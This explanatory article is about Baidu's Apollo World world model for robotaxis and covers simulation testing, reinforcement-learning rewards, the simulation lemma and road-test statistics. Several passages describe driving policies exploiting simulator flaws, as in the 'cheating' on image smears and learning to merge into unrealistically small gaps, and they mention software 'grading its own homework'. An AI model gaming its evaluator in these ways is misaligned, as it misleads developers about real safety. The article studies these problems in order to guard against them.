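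Failures at real junctions aren't independent, which is the best argument for testing whole trips. Suppose the car never fails in clear weather but fails at a tenth of all junctions in fog, and one trip in a hundred is foggy. It still handles 99.9 per cent of junctions correctly on average. Almost every foggy trip fails, but all the others succeed, so the car completes about 99 per cent of its trips, rather than the 96 per cent it would complete if failures were independent. Tests of separate junctions can't distinguish these two cases because the average is the same in both.

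Failures can also cause one another. Engineers usually start an isolated scene with the car in a sensible lane, but on a whole trip the car arrives at each junction wherever its earlier decisions have left it. If it moves left to pass a stopped lorry and stays there, it may have to cross two lanes in the last 150 metres before a right turn, with less than 11 seconds to do so at 50 km/h. A car that passes every lane-change test may still get into this position repeatedly.

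A whole trip also includes the pick-up and drop-off, when people stand, bend down and sometimes fall close to the car. This pedestrian fell in that setting, which a library of junction scenes would not include.

### What a long simulation costs

A 25-minute trip takes as much simulated time as a hundred 15-second scenes, and most of it is uneventful. Importance sampling helps, but in tests by Feng, Sun and colleagues its advantage shrank on longer trips. On a three-lane highway, they needed about 17,600 kilometres of altered traffic for 400-metre drives and about 45,000 kilometres for 25-kilometre trips.

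The simulator's own errors accumulate too. The generated pictures can drift, and the traffic can become unrealistic. If virtual drivers leave slightly too much space at every merge, queues that wouldn't form on the real road may build up over 20 minutes. Waymo's competition scores simulated agents over eight seconds, and a 20-minute trip is 150 times as long. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes keeping long simulations robust, realistic and reactive as an open challenge.

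Such errors can add up over a trip. Suppose that at each junction the simulator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a good driver fail, for example by letting a car appear from nowhere. Over 40 junctions, it would ruin about 4 per cent of trips, as many as the software's own mistakes ruined in the first example. About half the failures that engineers had to sort through would then be false alarms. Errors that make driving easier are worse, because engineers don't investigate trips that went well.

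A practical compromise is to use whole trips to find weak points and short scenes to study them. If the simulator saves its complete state every few seconds, engineers can return to ten seconds before a failure and rerun only that part. They can also compare traffic in the twentieth minute with traffic in the first, using real recordings from the same streets as a guide.

### Back to the car

Sia reports that the results feed into the development of the car's software. For the fallen pedestrian, engineers might correct how the software perceives objects close to the ground, add a check before the car pulls away, or use the scenes to train it. The rebuilt incident can then stay in a library of tests that every later version has to pass.

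Such a library becomes less useful if developers keep tuning the software to it. If they hold back some variations until the final check, they can see whether the car has learned to look for people on the ground or only to handle the scenes it has practised. They also need to test the fix on ordinary drives, because a car that waits for every plastic bag beside its wheels would pass the incident test but leave its passengers stuck at the kerb. A weighted set like Qian and colleagues' is better for finding that problem than a collection of dangerous scenes.

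New software may also fail in new situations, so developers have to repeat the search, though they may be able to reuse earlier work. Feng, Sun and colleagues reused their altered traffic, without retraining it, to test a second simulated driver and still needed only about a thousandth of the usual number of tests.

Road testing remains the last step before release. According to Gasgoo, Yang said a new version must drive 700,000 kilometres with a human safety operator, without meeting a dangerous situation, before it can carry passengers. Baidu hasn't said whether a version that does well in the virtual city can now drive fewer kilometres on the road.

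## How one AI can train another to drive

AI Driver's mistakes in Apollo World lead to improvement only when an engineer or a training program changes the software. Baidu's slogan, "let AI train AI", does not specify how this is done. A world model can be used to test the driving software, to supply extra examples for it to learn from, or as the environment in which it learns by trial and error.

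### Examiner, source of examples or practice ground

When a world model is used only for testing, it doesn't change the driving software. The world model runs a scene, a program records collisions, delays and broken rules, and engineers decide what to change. Testing can still affect how the car drives if, for example, engineers build twenty versions and release the one with the best score, even though no version learned anything during the test.

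A world model can add generated camera and lidar data to the recorded drives that the software learns to imitate. Each example must include the action a good driver would take. The recorded driver's action is still right if engineers change only the colour of the sky. But if they turn a dry road into a snowy one, the car has to brake earlier, so a person or another model has to work out a new action.

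Driving software that practices in a simulated world learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to higher reward more likely. This method needs a score but no recording of the right action, so the software can learn from situations that no human has driven through. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* distinguishes world models used to train one particular driving system from those that developers reuse for evaluation and synthetic data. It notes that training inside a learned model requires much less interaction with the real world, but makes the result sensitive to the model's errors and biases.

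Baidu's statements best support the role of examiner. Sia applies the slogan to testing, writing that virtual drives before deployment "effectively" let AI train AI. The other two roles have less support, because the reports that mention training don't explain how it works. DoNews writes that Apollo World does more than generate training material, and QbitAI compares it to a coach. 机器之心 comes closest to describing reinforcement learning when it writes that the car adjusts its next strategy according to feedback from the environment. But a car in any closed loop does that, whether or not its software changes afterwards.

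Baidu hasn't named a reward, a training algorithm or a version of AI Driver that was trained in Apollo World. Most likely, Baidu tests AI Driver there today and intends to train it there as well, though it may already do so by a method it hasn't described.

### The pupil

AI Driver is the end-to-end model that is gradually replacing Baidu's layered driving software. According to QbitAI, it already runs on some of the cars in commercial service in China. *Baidu stellt Weltmodell Apollo World vor* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that 100 robotaxis have the new architecture.

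Baidu reports a million driverless kilometres for end-to-end driving, about 0.4 per cent of Apollo Go's 240 million, so nearly all of the service's driverless record appears to come from the older software. Spread over 100 cars, a million kilometres is 10,000 each, or about 67 days at the 150 kilometres a day that QbitAI assumes for a test car. The total is enough to show that the new model can carry passengers, but it includes few of the rare events that Apollo World is supposed to supply.

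Developers usually begin training an end-to-end model by imitation, but Baidu hasn't said whether it did. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with this method. The network learns which actions accompany which pictures, but not why. It may learn that continuing the car's recent motion is nearly always right, and so predict well while largely ignoring the road. Recorded drives also contain few close calls, so the network gets little practice at avoiding collisions. Small steering errors build up too, as they do in simulated agents that learn by imitation.

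Trial and error can address all of these problems, but the network needs a suitable output. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes how the Chinese carmaker gave an existing end-to-end model a policy head, which gives probabilities for different actions, and a value head, which estimates future reward. If AI Driver produces only a single path, Baidu would need to make a similar change before using most reinforcement learning methods.

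### A reward for merging

Training proceeds in rounds. The driver goes through many simulated scenes with its current weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a program assigns a reward r(t) to each step. The training program then changes the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely, and the next round starts with the changed driver. The goal is a policy π, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return

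J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ·r(t) ].

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At ten decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives a crash ten seconds away 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. A crash a minute away gets only 0.24 per cent, so the driver would hardly learn that an early lane choice can ruin a turn later in the trip. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight at one minute to 55 per cent.

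Suppose a robotaxi needs to merge. It loses 0.05 points of reward for each second it takes, 0.5 points if the driver behind has to brake hard, and 100 points for a crash. In the simulator, the two options work out as follows, ignoring the discount on later rewards over so short a time.

| | Pull in now | Wait for a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 seconds: −0.15 | 8 seconds: −0.40 |
| Hard braking behind | 1 in 5 merges: −0.10 | None: 0 |
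| Crash | 1 in 1,000 merges: −0.10 | 1 in 100,000 merges: −0.001 |
| Expected return | −0.35 | −0.401 |

Training will favour pulling in now. The reward is a bad one, since no robotaxi company could accept a crash in every thousand merges to save five seconds. With a penalty of 1,000 points, pulling in scores −1.25 and waiting scores −0.41, so training will favour waiting.

However, the driver learns nothing from a large penalty until it crashes. There is a 61 per cent chance that 500 quick merges will include no crash, and a driver trained on 500 crash-free merges will learn that pulling in is faster and harmless. When a crash does happen, the huge penalty pushes the weights sharply the other way. Developers therefore add smaller, more frequent rewards, such as one for keeping a safe gap.

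The simulated traffic must also behave like real traffic. Suppose the penalty is the original 100, but real drivers give way slightly less often than simulated ones, so that pulling in causes two crashes per thousand merges. The true return from pulling in is then −0.45, which is worse than waiting. The training program would still choose to pull in, because it uses only the simulator's figure.

The program also has to decide which of many actions deserves the credit or blame. A common method compares the value head's forecasts before and after each action:

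δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t),

where V(t) is the forecast return from step t onwards. Suppose the forecast is −0.35 as the robotaxi begins to move over. Half a second later the driver behind eases off, and the forecast rises to −0.15. With 0.025 points off for the half-second, and γ close to 1, δ is +0.175, so moving over becomes more likely in that situation. If the driver behind speeds up instead and the forecast falls to −2, δ is −1.675 and moving over becomes less likely. The program passes part of each δ back to earlier actions too, since a crash often starts with a decision made several seconds before.

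### Practising in rebuilt streets

Gao and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics tried this kind of training in an experiment called RAD. They selected recordings of risky, dense traffic and rebuilt each one as a 3D scene made of Gaussian splats, the soft-edged blobs described earlier. Many copies of the driver then practised in parallel, each in a scene chosen at random.

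The driver learned in three stages. It first learned to recognise lanes, traffic signals and other road users from camera images. It then learned to imitate expert human drivers, which gave it reasonable habits before any trial and error. In the last stage, it alternated between reinforcement learning and further imitation of real drives.

The reward consisted entirely of penalties for hitting a moving or fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far from the direction of that path. Any of these ended the run, because the rebuilt scene usually produces poor images afterwards. The AI driver therefore never practised what to do after such mistakes, such as mounting a kerb.

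Every half-second, the driver chose its steering and its speed separately, and the researchers split the rewards the same way. The penalty for hitting a moving object applied only to the speed choice, and the other three penalties applied only to the steering. This makes learning faster because the program has fewer combinations to sort out. It also means the collision penalty encourages the car to slow down for a cyclist but not to steer around them.

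In reconstructed scenes that weren't used in training, RAD's collision rate was a third of that of drivers trained only by imitation. This is good evidence that trial and error teaches a driver something imitation doesn't. It is weaker evidence about dense traffic, because other road users in RAD's scenes only replayed their recorded movements. A replayed car doesn't brake for a robotaxi that merges early, so training may make the driver timid. Apollo World's simulated road users react to the driver, which could solve this problem, but the driver could become too aggressive if they give way too readily.

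### Learning recovery from a world model

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes training an AI driver in a learned world model without a reward. The American company comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system, wanted its driver to learn to recover from its own errors. The driver steered inside video generated by the world model, which also produced a path back to good driving from wherever the driver ended up. The driver learned to follow that path. The world model is therefore a source of examples, which it creates in response to the driver's own mistakes.

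To supply that path, the model needs an endpoint, so the researchers gave it one second of the real recording from a few seconds later. The model then generated the video in between. If the driver drifts to the left edge of its lane and the later frames show the car in the middle, the path leads back to the middle. The researchers call this "recovery pressure" and found that a model without the later frames didn't produce it.

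This model fails Baidu's causality requirement because it uses the future to generate the present. It is still useful for training, which suggests that the requirement suits testing better than training. But the recorded future also limits what the AI driver can learn. Each simulation heads towards an outcome that a human driver reached safely, so the AI driver practises returning to its lane but gets very little experience of what happens if it doesn't.

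The main version of the model had 500 million parameters and learned from 400,000 one-minute recordings, about 6,700 hours. At five frames a second, that is 120 million moments, roughly an eighth of the billion frames Baidu reports. The model used only camera images, which were small (128 × 256 pixels).

The resulting driver learned to keep its lane and change lanes, and comma.ai put it into a driver-assistance product. The researchers believe it was the first driver trained this way to run on real roads. This shows that such training can transfer to a real car, but a human has to supervise the product, so it doesn't show that the training can make a car safe without one.

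### Self-play, Xiaomi and Tesla

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple relied less on human driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their AI driver learned entirely by reinforcement learning, driving among copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

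The simulator could cover that distance because it generated no camera or lidar data. It gave the driver the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, which is input that an end-to-end model like AI Driver can't use. At the 100,000 kilometres a day that Baidu reports, Apollo World would take about 44 years to simulate the same distance, far too long to train a driver from scratch. If Baidu uses reinforcement learning, it will almost certainly use it to improve a driver that has already learned the basics from recordings, as in RAD.

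Xiaomi uses that arrangement, and its system is the closest published match to the strongest reading of Baidu's slogan. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, an already capable end-to-end driving model proposes a path. A path-tracking module and a model of the car's dynamics then calculate where the car will actually be. The world model generates what happens next and returns a reward, which the training program uses to update the driving model.

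According to *世界模型变天了*, Tesla described three uses for its world models at the robotics conference CoRL in November 2026: evaluating what would have happened after a different action, testing new driving software in a closed loop, and reinforcement learning in a closed loop. The third use trains the driving software rather than testing it. Tesla is explicit about this step, which Baidu leaves vague, but the article gives no figures for how much it improved Tesla's driving.

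The same article mentions Reality View, a feature of Tesla's driver-assistance software that rebuilds the 3D scene around the car from its cameras within 220 milliseconds. It quotes a Chinese brokerage as saying this shows Tesla's world model is mature enough to serve both cars and robots. Rebuilding the present scene quickly doesn't show that the model predicts other drivers' behavior well, which reinforcement learning requires.

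### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning trains the driving AI to take the actions that earn the most reward in the simulator. If an error in the simulator gives an action more reward than it would earn on the road, the AI will tend to learn that action, because the training program can't distinguish a reward for good driving from a reward for exploiting the error.

Goff and colleagues saw something similar in an older simulator, even without a reward. The simulator estimated the distance to each point in a recorded image, then shifted the points to show the road from a slightly different position. The further the simulated car was from the recorded path, the more the image smeared. The driver was trained to steer back to that path, so it could learn to work out the correction from the smears instead of the lane markings. Real cameras don't produce these smears, so a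 driver that relied on them would lose that guidance on the road. The researchers called relying on the smears "cheating", and it was one of their reasons for developing the learned world model.

In 1,500 test runs of that world model, the researchers moved the simulated car half a metre sideways over 25 frames, but the generated video showed it moving less than that on average. Such errors could affect a driver trained on the video. For example, if the video shows 40 centimetres whenever the car is really 50 centimetres off centre, the driver may learn to steer back 50 centimetres when the picture shows 40, and so overcorrect by a quarter on a real road.

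Faults in how the simulated traffic behaves are harder to notice because the pictures can look perfect. If simulated drivers give way too easily, the robotaxi will learn to merge into smaller and smaller gaps. The self-play driver that Distelzweig and colleagues tested had similarly adapted to copies of itself.

Some of this happens even when developers use the simulator only for testing. Suppose twenty versions of the software are equally good, and each one's simulated score differs from its true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest scorer's result will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Running that version again will reveal the error if it was due to chance, but if the simulated traffic suits its style of driving, it will score too high every time. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it compares a vast number of slightly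 different versions and moves towards whichever scores best.

机器之心 describes Apollo World as both AI Driver's coach and its examiner. If Baidu trains AI Driver in Apollo World, tests in the same world model can't provide independent evidence that the training worked, because a fault that taught the driver a bad habit would also make that habit score well.

### The simulation lemma

If a simulator is nearly right at every step, the return it predicts for a driver will be close to the driver's real return, but the possible gap grows quickly with the length of the drive. Researchers call this result the simulation lemma, and Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of it in the late 1990s.

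Let ε be the largest error the simulator makes in the probability of any event at the next step, given the situation and the car's action. Let R be the difference between the best and worst possible reward for one step. Suppose the real world and the simulator run side by side from the same start with the same driver. At each step, one can pair their random outcomes so that the two stay identical with probability at least 1 − ε.

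After t steps, the chance that they have separated is therefore at most t·ε. While they are identical, they give the same reward, and once they have separated, they can differ by at most R per step. Adding this up over a drive with rewards at T steps, the first of them in the shared starting situation, gives

| J_real(π) − J_sim(π) | ≤ ε·R·( 0 + 1 + … + (T−1) ) = ε·R·T(T−1)/2.

The limit grows with the square of the drive's length, because a longer drive has both more chances to separate and more time for the difference to add up. The table shows the result for ten steps a second and ε = 0.0001, which would require an extremely accurate simulator. The last column shows what the same argument gives for a single event, such as a crash at any point in the drive.

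| Length of drive | Steps | Largest gap in return, as a share of the maximum possible | Largest gap in the probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-second merge | 50 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 15-second scene | 150 | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 6% | 11% |
| 20-minute trip | 12,000 | 60% | 70% |

For driving rewards with a discount γ, the equivalent limit is ε·R·γ/(1−γ)². Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the driver take account of events a minute away, but it also makes the limit about a hundred times larger, so a driver that plans further ahead needs a much better simulator.

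The lemma also applies to training. If its limit on the simulator's error is B for every driving policy, the policy that scores best in the simulator can be at most 2B worse in reality than the best possible policy. The simulator may score the first up to B too high and the second up to B too low, which could rank the wrong policy first.

The table shows worst cases. A real simulator can do much better, because errors often cancel out and a careful driver will make the two worlds match again after many small differences. However, the lemma does not prove that it does.

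The guarantee is of little practical use for rare crashes. To be sure of a crash rate to within one in a million merges, a developer would need ε to be below about 0.00000002 at every step. No developer could confirm this from recorded traffic, because it would take at least tens of millions of examples of practically the same situation.

The lemma also requires the simulator to be accurate in the situations the new driver encounters, but developers usually measure accuracy on recordings of an older driver or of humans. If training leads the new driver to spend more time in situations where the simulator is inaccurate, an ε measured on ordinary traffic will be far too low.

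### Keeping the training honest

Developers can keep the driver close to situations that the simulator gets right by mixing in real data. In effect, RAD's alternating rounds look for a policy that makes this total as large as possible:

J_sim(π) + β·E_real[ log π(a | y) ].

The second term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the action a that a human took after receiving the real sensor data y. The policy therefore learns a manoeuvre that no human would try only if it earns a lot of simulated reward. The weight β has to be high enough to discourage such manoeuvres, but not so high that training becomes imitation again. During the last stage, Gao and colleagues also froze the parts of the network that recognise lanes and road users, so that those parts couldn't learn to depend on flaws in the rebuilt images. The image encoder still could, because they left it trainable.

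Simulated runs can also start from recorded moments of real driving. Under the simulation lemma, 240 separate five-second runs of this kind have a combined error limit about 245 times lower than that of one 20-minute run. But short runs end before the later consequences of the driver's choices appear, and Baidu wants to test those consequences with whole trips. A value head can estimate what would follow each short run, but it will have learned much of its forecast from the same simulator.

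Another remedy is to reduce the reward where the simulator is unsure. Developers train several world models on the same recordings with different random starting weights, and use

r(t) − κ·u(t)

as the reward, where u(t) measures how much the models disagree and κ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose five models estimate the crash risk of an ordinary merge at 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 per thousand, an average of 1.0. For an unusual merge along the hard shoulder, four of them say zero and one says 3, an average of 0.6. The unusual merge looks safer on average, but the models' disagreement about it is a warning that they have few examples to go on. With a large enough κ, training will prefer the ordinary merge.

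This fails when all the models are wrong in the same way. If the recordings contain no driver who speeds up to close a gap, five models trained on them will probably all predict that nobody does. A large penalty also steers training away from rare situations, although practising those safely is one of the main reasons to have a simulator.

Developers can vary quantities they know are uncertain. Goff and colleagues simulated effects such as wind and delayed steering so that their driver wouldn't depend on one exact response from the car. Because their world model takes the car's position as its input, they could change these settings without retraining the model. The equivalent for Apollo World would be to vary how often other drivers give way, across a range wide enough to include the real rate.

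None of these methods corrects the simulator itself. To do that, developers have to put the new driver on real roads, compare the results with the world model's predictions, and retrain the model on the differences. For example, a new driver that merges earlier than the old one will produce recordings of how people respond to early merges, which were scarce before. These road tests have to begin under supervision, because they are meant to find where the training went wrong.

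Baidu already has a suitable stage in its process, the 700,000 kilometres that each version drives with a safety operator. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 23,000 hours of driving by the software whose behaviour the world model needs to get right. Baidu hasn't said whether it retrains Apollo World on those drives. If it does, it will need to keep a copy of the old simulator, because otherwise a better score could mean either that AI Driver has improved or that the virtual city has become easier to drive in.

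## What 100,000 simulated kilometres a day amounts to

Baidu says Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day. Sia, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* and QbitAI report that, according to Baidu, a single test car with a safety driver would take about three years to cover that distance. 东方财富网 and 机器之心 credit both figures to unnamed people in the industry, in almost identical words. The two reports probably drew on the same text, so they don't independently confirm the figures.

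### The car in the comparison

The test car in the comparison takes three years to drive 100,000 kilometres, which is about 91 kilometres a day, or three hours of driving at 30 km/h. Elsewhere in the same article, QbitAI assumes 150 kilometres a day, which would cut the time to about 1.8 years. Days off may explain much of the difference, since a car that drives 150 kilometres on 250 working days a year needs about 2.7 years. Baidu hasn't published its calculation.

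The same distance can sound much longer or shorter depending on how far the imagined car drives each day. Waymo's *Off road, but not offline* (2020) equates one day of its simulation, around 20 million miles, with more than 100 years of real driving. At exactly 100 years, the car covers about 880 kilometres a day, or 37 km/h around the clock. That car would drive Apollo World's 100,000 kilometres in less than four months. Baidu's slower car would need about 970 years to match Waymo's one day.

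The number of kilometres is therefore more informative than the number of years, but it is a maximum ("up to"), and Baidu hasn't given an average.

### 139 simulations at once

A simulated car that drives at 30 km/h in real time covers 720 kilometres in 24 hours, so reaching 100,000 kilometres a day takes about 139 simulations running continuously. If each ran at half real-time speed, Baidu would need about 278. These are modest numbers for a large internet company, so the claim is plausible.

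At the same speed, a 25-minute trip is 12.5 kilometres long, so the daily total equals 8,000 such trips, or about 3,300 hours of driving. Sampled 30 times a second, that driving comes to 360 million moments. If Baidu counts each moment as one frame, Apollo World could generate more frames in three days than the billion it was trained on.

If the car fails on one trip in 25, as in the earlier example, 8,000 trips produce 320 failures a day that someone has to find. A program can easily count collisions, but awkward lane changes and needless stops are harder to detect. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI "critic" that looks for such behaviour in both real and simulated driving, which lets engineers concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Baidu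 hasn't described how it reviews Apollo World's trips.

### Seven days instead of months

Gasgoo and Lucia both report Yang Ze as saying that each software version undergoes more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average. Apollo World could simulate 700,000 kilometres in seven days. The table shows how long real cars would take.

| Test fleet | At 91 km a day per car | At 150 km a day per car |
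|---|---|---|
| 1 car | 21 years | 12.8 years |
| 100 cars | 77 days | 47 days |
| 1,000 cars | 8 days | 5 days |

Apollo World covers kilometres about seven to eleven times as fast as 100 cars. That gain is useful but much less dramatic than the headline figure of three years in a day, which compares a whole computing cluster with one car. A company with 1,000 test cars could match Apollo World's pace on the road, though it would have to pay for the cars and their safety operators.

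The time saved grows if validation has to be repeated, and Gasgoo notes that each new city or extended service area requires a fresh round. If each of Apollo Go's 28 cities needed the full 700,000 kilometres, the total would be 19.6 million. A fleet of 100 cars would need about 3.6 years to drive that at the higher daily distance, while Apollo World would need 196 days to simulate it. But a new city probably doesn't need the full distance, and Baidu still requires the road test.

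### The rule of three

According to Yang, a version must complete its road test without meeting a dangerous situation. Suppose such situations occur at random, at an average rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of meeting none in n kilometres is

e^(−λn).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

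Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the software drives 700,000 kilometres without a dangerous situation, the test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below one per 233,000 kilometres. The software may be far safer, but this test alone can't show it.

The test is good at rejecting bad software, since a version that gets into a dangerous situation every 100,000 kilometres has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing. But it is poor at separating adequate software from excellent software. A version with one dangerous situation per 700,000 kilometres passes 37 per cent of the time, while a version ten times safer than that fails about 10 per cent of the time.

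A pass is weaker evidence if Baidu tested several versions. Suppose it tested 14, each with a true rate of one dangerous situation per 233,000 kilometres. Each would have a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be about even (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51). To interpret a pass, an outsider would need to know how many versions had failed.

The meaning of "dangerous" matters too. If one dangerous situation in ten leads to a crash, a clean test supports a crash rate below one per 2.3 million kilometres, which is a much stronger result. But Baidu hasn't defined the term or published such a ratio. A safety operator who takes over early may also prevent a situation from becoming dangerous enough to count.

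### Comparison with human drivers

American police recorded 6.18 million crashes in 2024, or one for every 858,000 kilometres driven, according to figures in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. There was an injury crash every 3.16 million kilometres and a fatal crash every 146 million.

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual car is in a crash more often than these figures suggest. The National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit, lists NHTSA's counts of the vehicles involved alongside its own estimate, which includes unreported crashes. The table uses those counts to show how far a car would have to drive without such a crash to demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, that its crash rate is no higher than the American average.

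| Type of crash | Average distance per vehicle involved | Crash-free distance needed | 100 cars at 150 km a day | At 100,000 km a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including unreported | 228,000 km | 680,000 km | 45 days | 7 days |
| Police-reported | 484,000 km | 1.45 million km | 97 days | 15 days |
| With injuries | 1.72 million km | 5.2 million km | 345 days | 52 days |
| Fatal | 95 million km | 286 million km | 52 years | 8 years |

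Baidu's 700,000 kilometres is just enough for the first row, which covers mostly minor damage. It is less than half the distance needed for the second row and about 0.25 per cent of the distance needed for fatal crashes. The American averages are only a rough guide for Apollo Go, because they include motorways, country roads and drunk drivers, and because most of the cities where Apollo Go operates are in China.

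This argument comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a car would have to drive 275 million miles (about 443 million kilometres) without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. This distance is longer than the one in the table because they counted deaths per mile rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives an official estimate for 2025 that is almost the same, at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

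Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. It would cover about 96,600 kilometres a day, nearly as much as Apollo World simulates, and would still need 12.5 years.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing it is no worse. Let H be the human crash rate per kilometre and A the share of crashes that the car avoids. For a test at 95 per cent confidence with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula becomes

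n = (1 − A)·(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²·H).

A small safety improvement takes far more driving to establish than a large one. If a robotaxi has 20 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the average vehicle, it takes about 60 million kilometres to show this. That is 600 days at Apollo World's pace, or 11 years for 100 cars each driving 150 kilometres a day. If the robotaxi has half as many crashes, 6 million kilometres is enough.

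Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone and listed simulation among the methods that should supplement it. One objection to their calculation is that it ignores any evidence about the car other than its mileage. A researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety specialists, that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives.

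A simple example shows how much that confidence matters. Suppose a new version meets danger either once in 10 million kilometres or once in 200,000. A 700,000-kilometre test with no danger is about 31 times as likely with the good version as with the bad one. If engineers gave the good version a 50 per cent chance before the test, they should give it 97 per cent afterwards. If they started at 10 per cent, they should end at 77 per cent. Good results in Apollo World could justify a higher starting figure, if they carry over to real roads.

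### Waymo's billions of miles

Waymo reported much larger simulated distances years before Apollo World. Waymo (2017) reported 2.5 billion simulated miles for the previous year, an average of about 11 million kilometres a day, with more than 25,000 virtual cars in use. *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (Waymo, 2018) put the cumulative total at nearly 7 billion miles in October 2018. The total had passed 15 billion by April 2020, when Waymo was simulating around 32 million kilometres a day, about 320 times Baidu's figure.

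Waymo's August 2026 article mentions "tens of billions" of simulated miles but does not make clear whether that is a weekly figure or a total. A total would fit the earlier numbers, since 20 million miles a day would have added about 46 billion miles since April 2020. A weekly figure would mean that Waymo's daily distance had grown at least seventyfold.

Baidu and Waymo may be counting different things, so these distances don't show that Waymo's simulator is 320 times as useful. In 2017, Waymo's virtual cars practised difficult situations or drove its recorded miles again. By 2020, Waymo could make other simulated road users react and could generate sensor data for the car's new position, but it didn't say how many of its simulated miles included either feature.

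A simple traffic simulation that tracks 50 road users with five numbers each, ten times a second, produces 300,000 numbers per kilometre at 30 km/h. Seven full-HD cameras at the same rate produce about 52 billion, not counting lidar points. The computation needed doesn't rise in exact proportion, but a kilometre with sensor data still takes far more of it to simulate.

Only kilometres simulated with sensor data can test whether the software detects a cyclist against a low sun, and AI Driver can't drive without such data. If the generated data are realistic enough, 100,000 of these kilometres could be more useful for Baidu's purpose than millions without sensor data.

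### Why the choice of scenes matters more

Waymo wrote in 2020 that "not every mile is created equally," since a driver makes fewer decisions on a highway than in the middle of San Francisco. It therefore picked the most interesting encounters from its real driving and varied them, for example by making an oncoming car speed or distracting the driver behind.

Suppose engineers want to test a situation that occurs once in a million kilometres. If Apollo World reproduced ordinary traffic, the situation would come up about once every ten days at the full capacity of 100,000 kilometres a day. If every run instead started 200 metres before the situation and ended there, the same daily distance would contain 500,000 encounters, five million times as many.

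Measuring distance can favour less useful tests. A simulated car on an empty motorway at 120 km/h covers four times the distance per hour of one in a city at 30 km/h, but tests much less. Short, difficult scenes add little to the total, and a car that repeats the same easy route every day adds as much as one that explores a new district.

The 500,000 encounters would still show only how the car handles that one situation. To estimate a crash rate, engineers would need a method such as importance sampling. With the speed-up that Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved on short highway drives, a day's 100,000 kilometres could estimate the rate as precisely as about 210 million kilometres of ordinary simulated traffic.

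Baidu's figure of 100,000 simulated kilometres a day would be much more informative if the company also published how many distinct situations those kilometres contain, how it chose those situations, and how many faults engineers found in simulation and then confirmed on the road.

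## Whether results in simulation hold on real roads

Engineers can rely on a fault or a clean drive in Apollo World only if the real car would behave the same way on the road. They call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on real roads the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world hides real faults and creates false confidence, while a harder one makes engineers waste time on faults the real car doesn't have.

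Engineers measure both errors by running the same test with a real car and in simulation, using the same version of the driving software. They compare what the software detected, which path it chose and how each drive ended.

*Drive Right* (2023) reports the results of an early test of this kind, which used Apollo 3.5, an old version of the open-source driving software from Baidu's Apollo project. Researchers ran test cases in a conventional simulator and repeated them at GoMentum Station, a test track in California. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 per cent were also unsafe on the track, so more than a third of the alarms were false. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were also safe on the track, so about one pass in 15 was false. The percentages fit counts as small as 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If those were the counts, the true share of false passes could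 be as high as 28 per cent.

### Appearance, perception, decisions and crashes

A realistic appearance is the easiest thing to show, because engineers don't need to repeat any drive or run any driving software. They calculate how much a large set of generated videos differs statistically from a large set of real ones. A good score means that the simulated streets look like real streets in general, but the driving software may still react to them differently than it would to real streets.

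To compare perception errors, engineers need a real and a simulated version of the same scene and a record of what was in it. Equal error rates can hide different errors. For example, the software might miss 5 per cent of pedestrians in both versions, but miss people in dark clothes at dusk on the road and distant people in bright sunshine in the simulator. Fixing the simulated misses would then do nothing for the real ones. For end-to-end models, which may not list the objects they detect, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest making the same controlled change to the input in both settings, such as dimming the light, and comparing how the driving changes.

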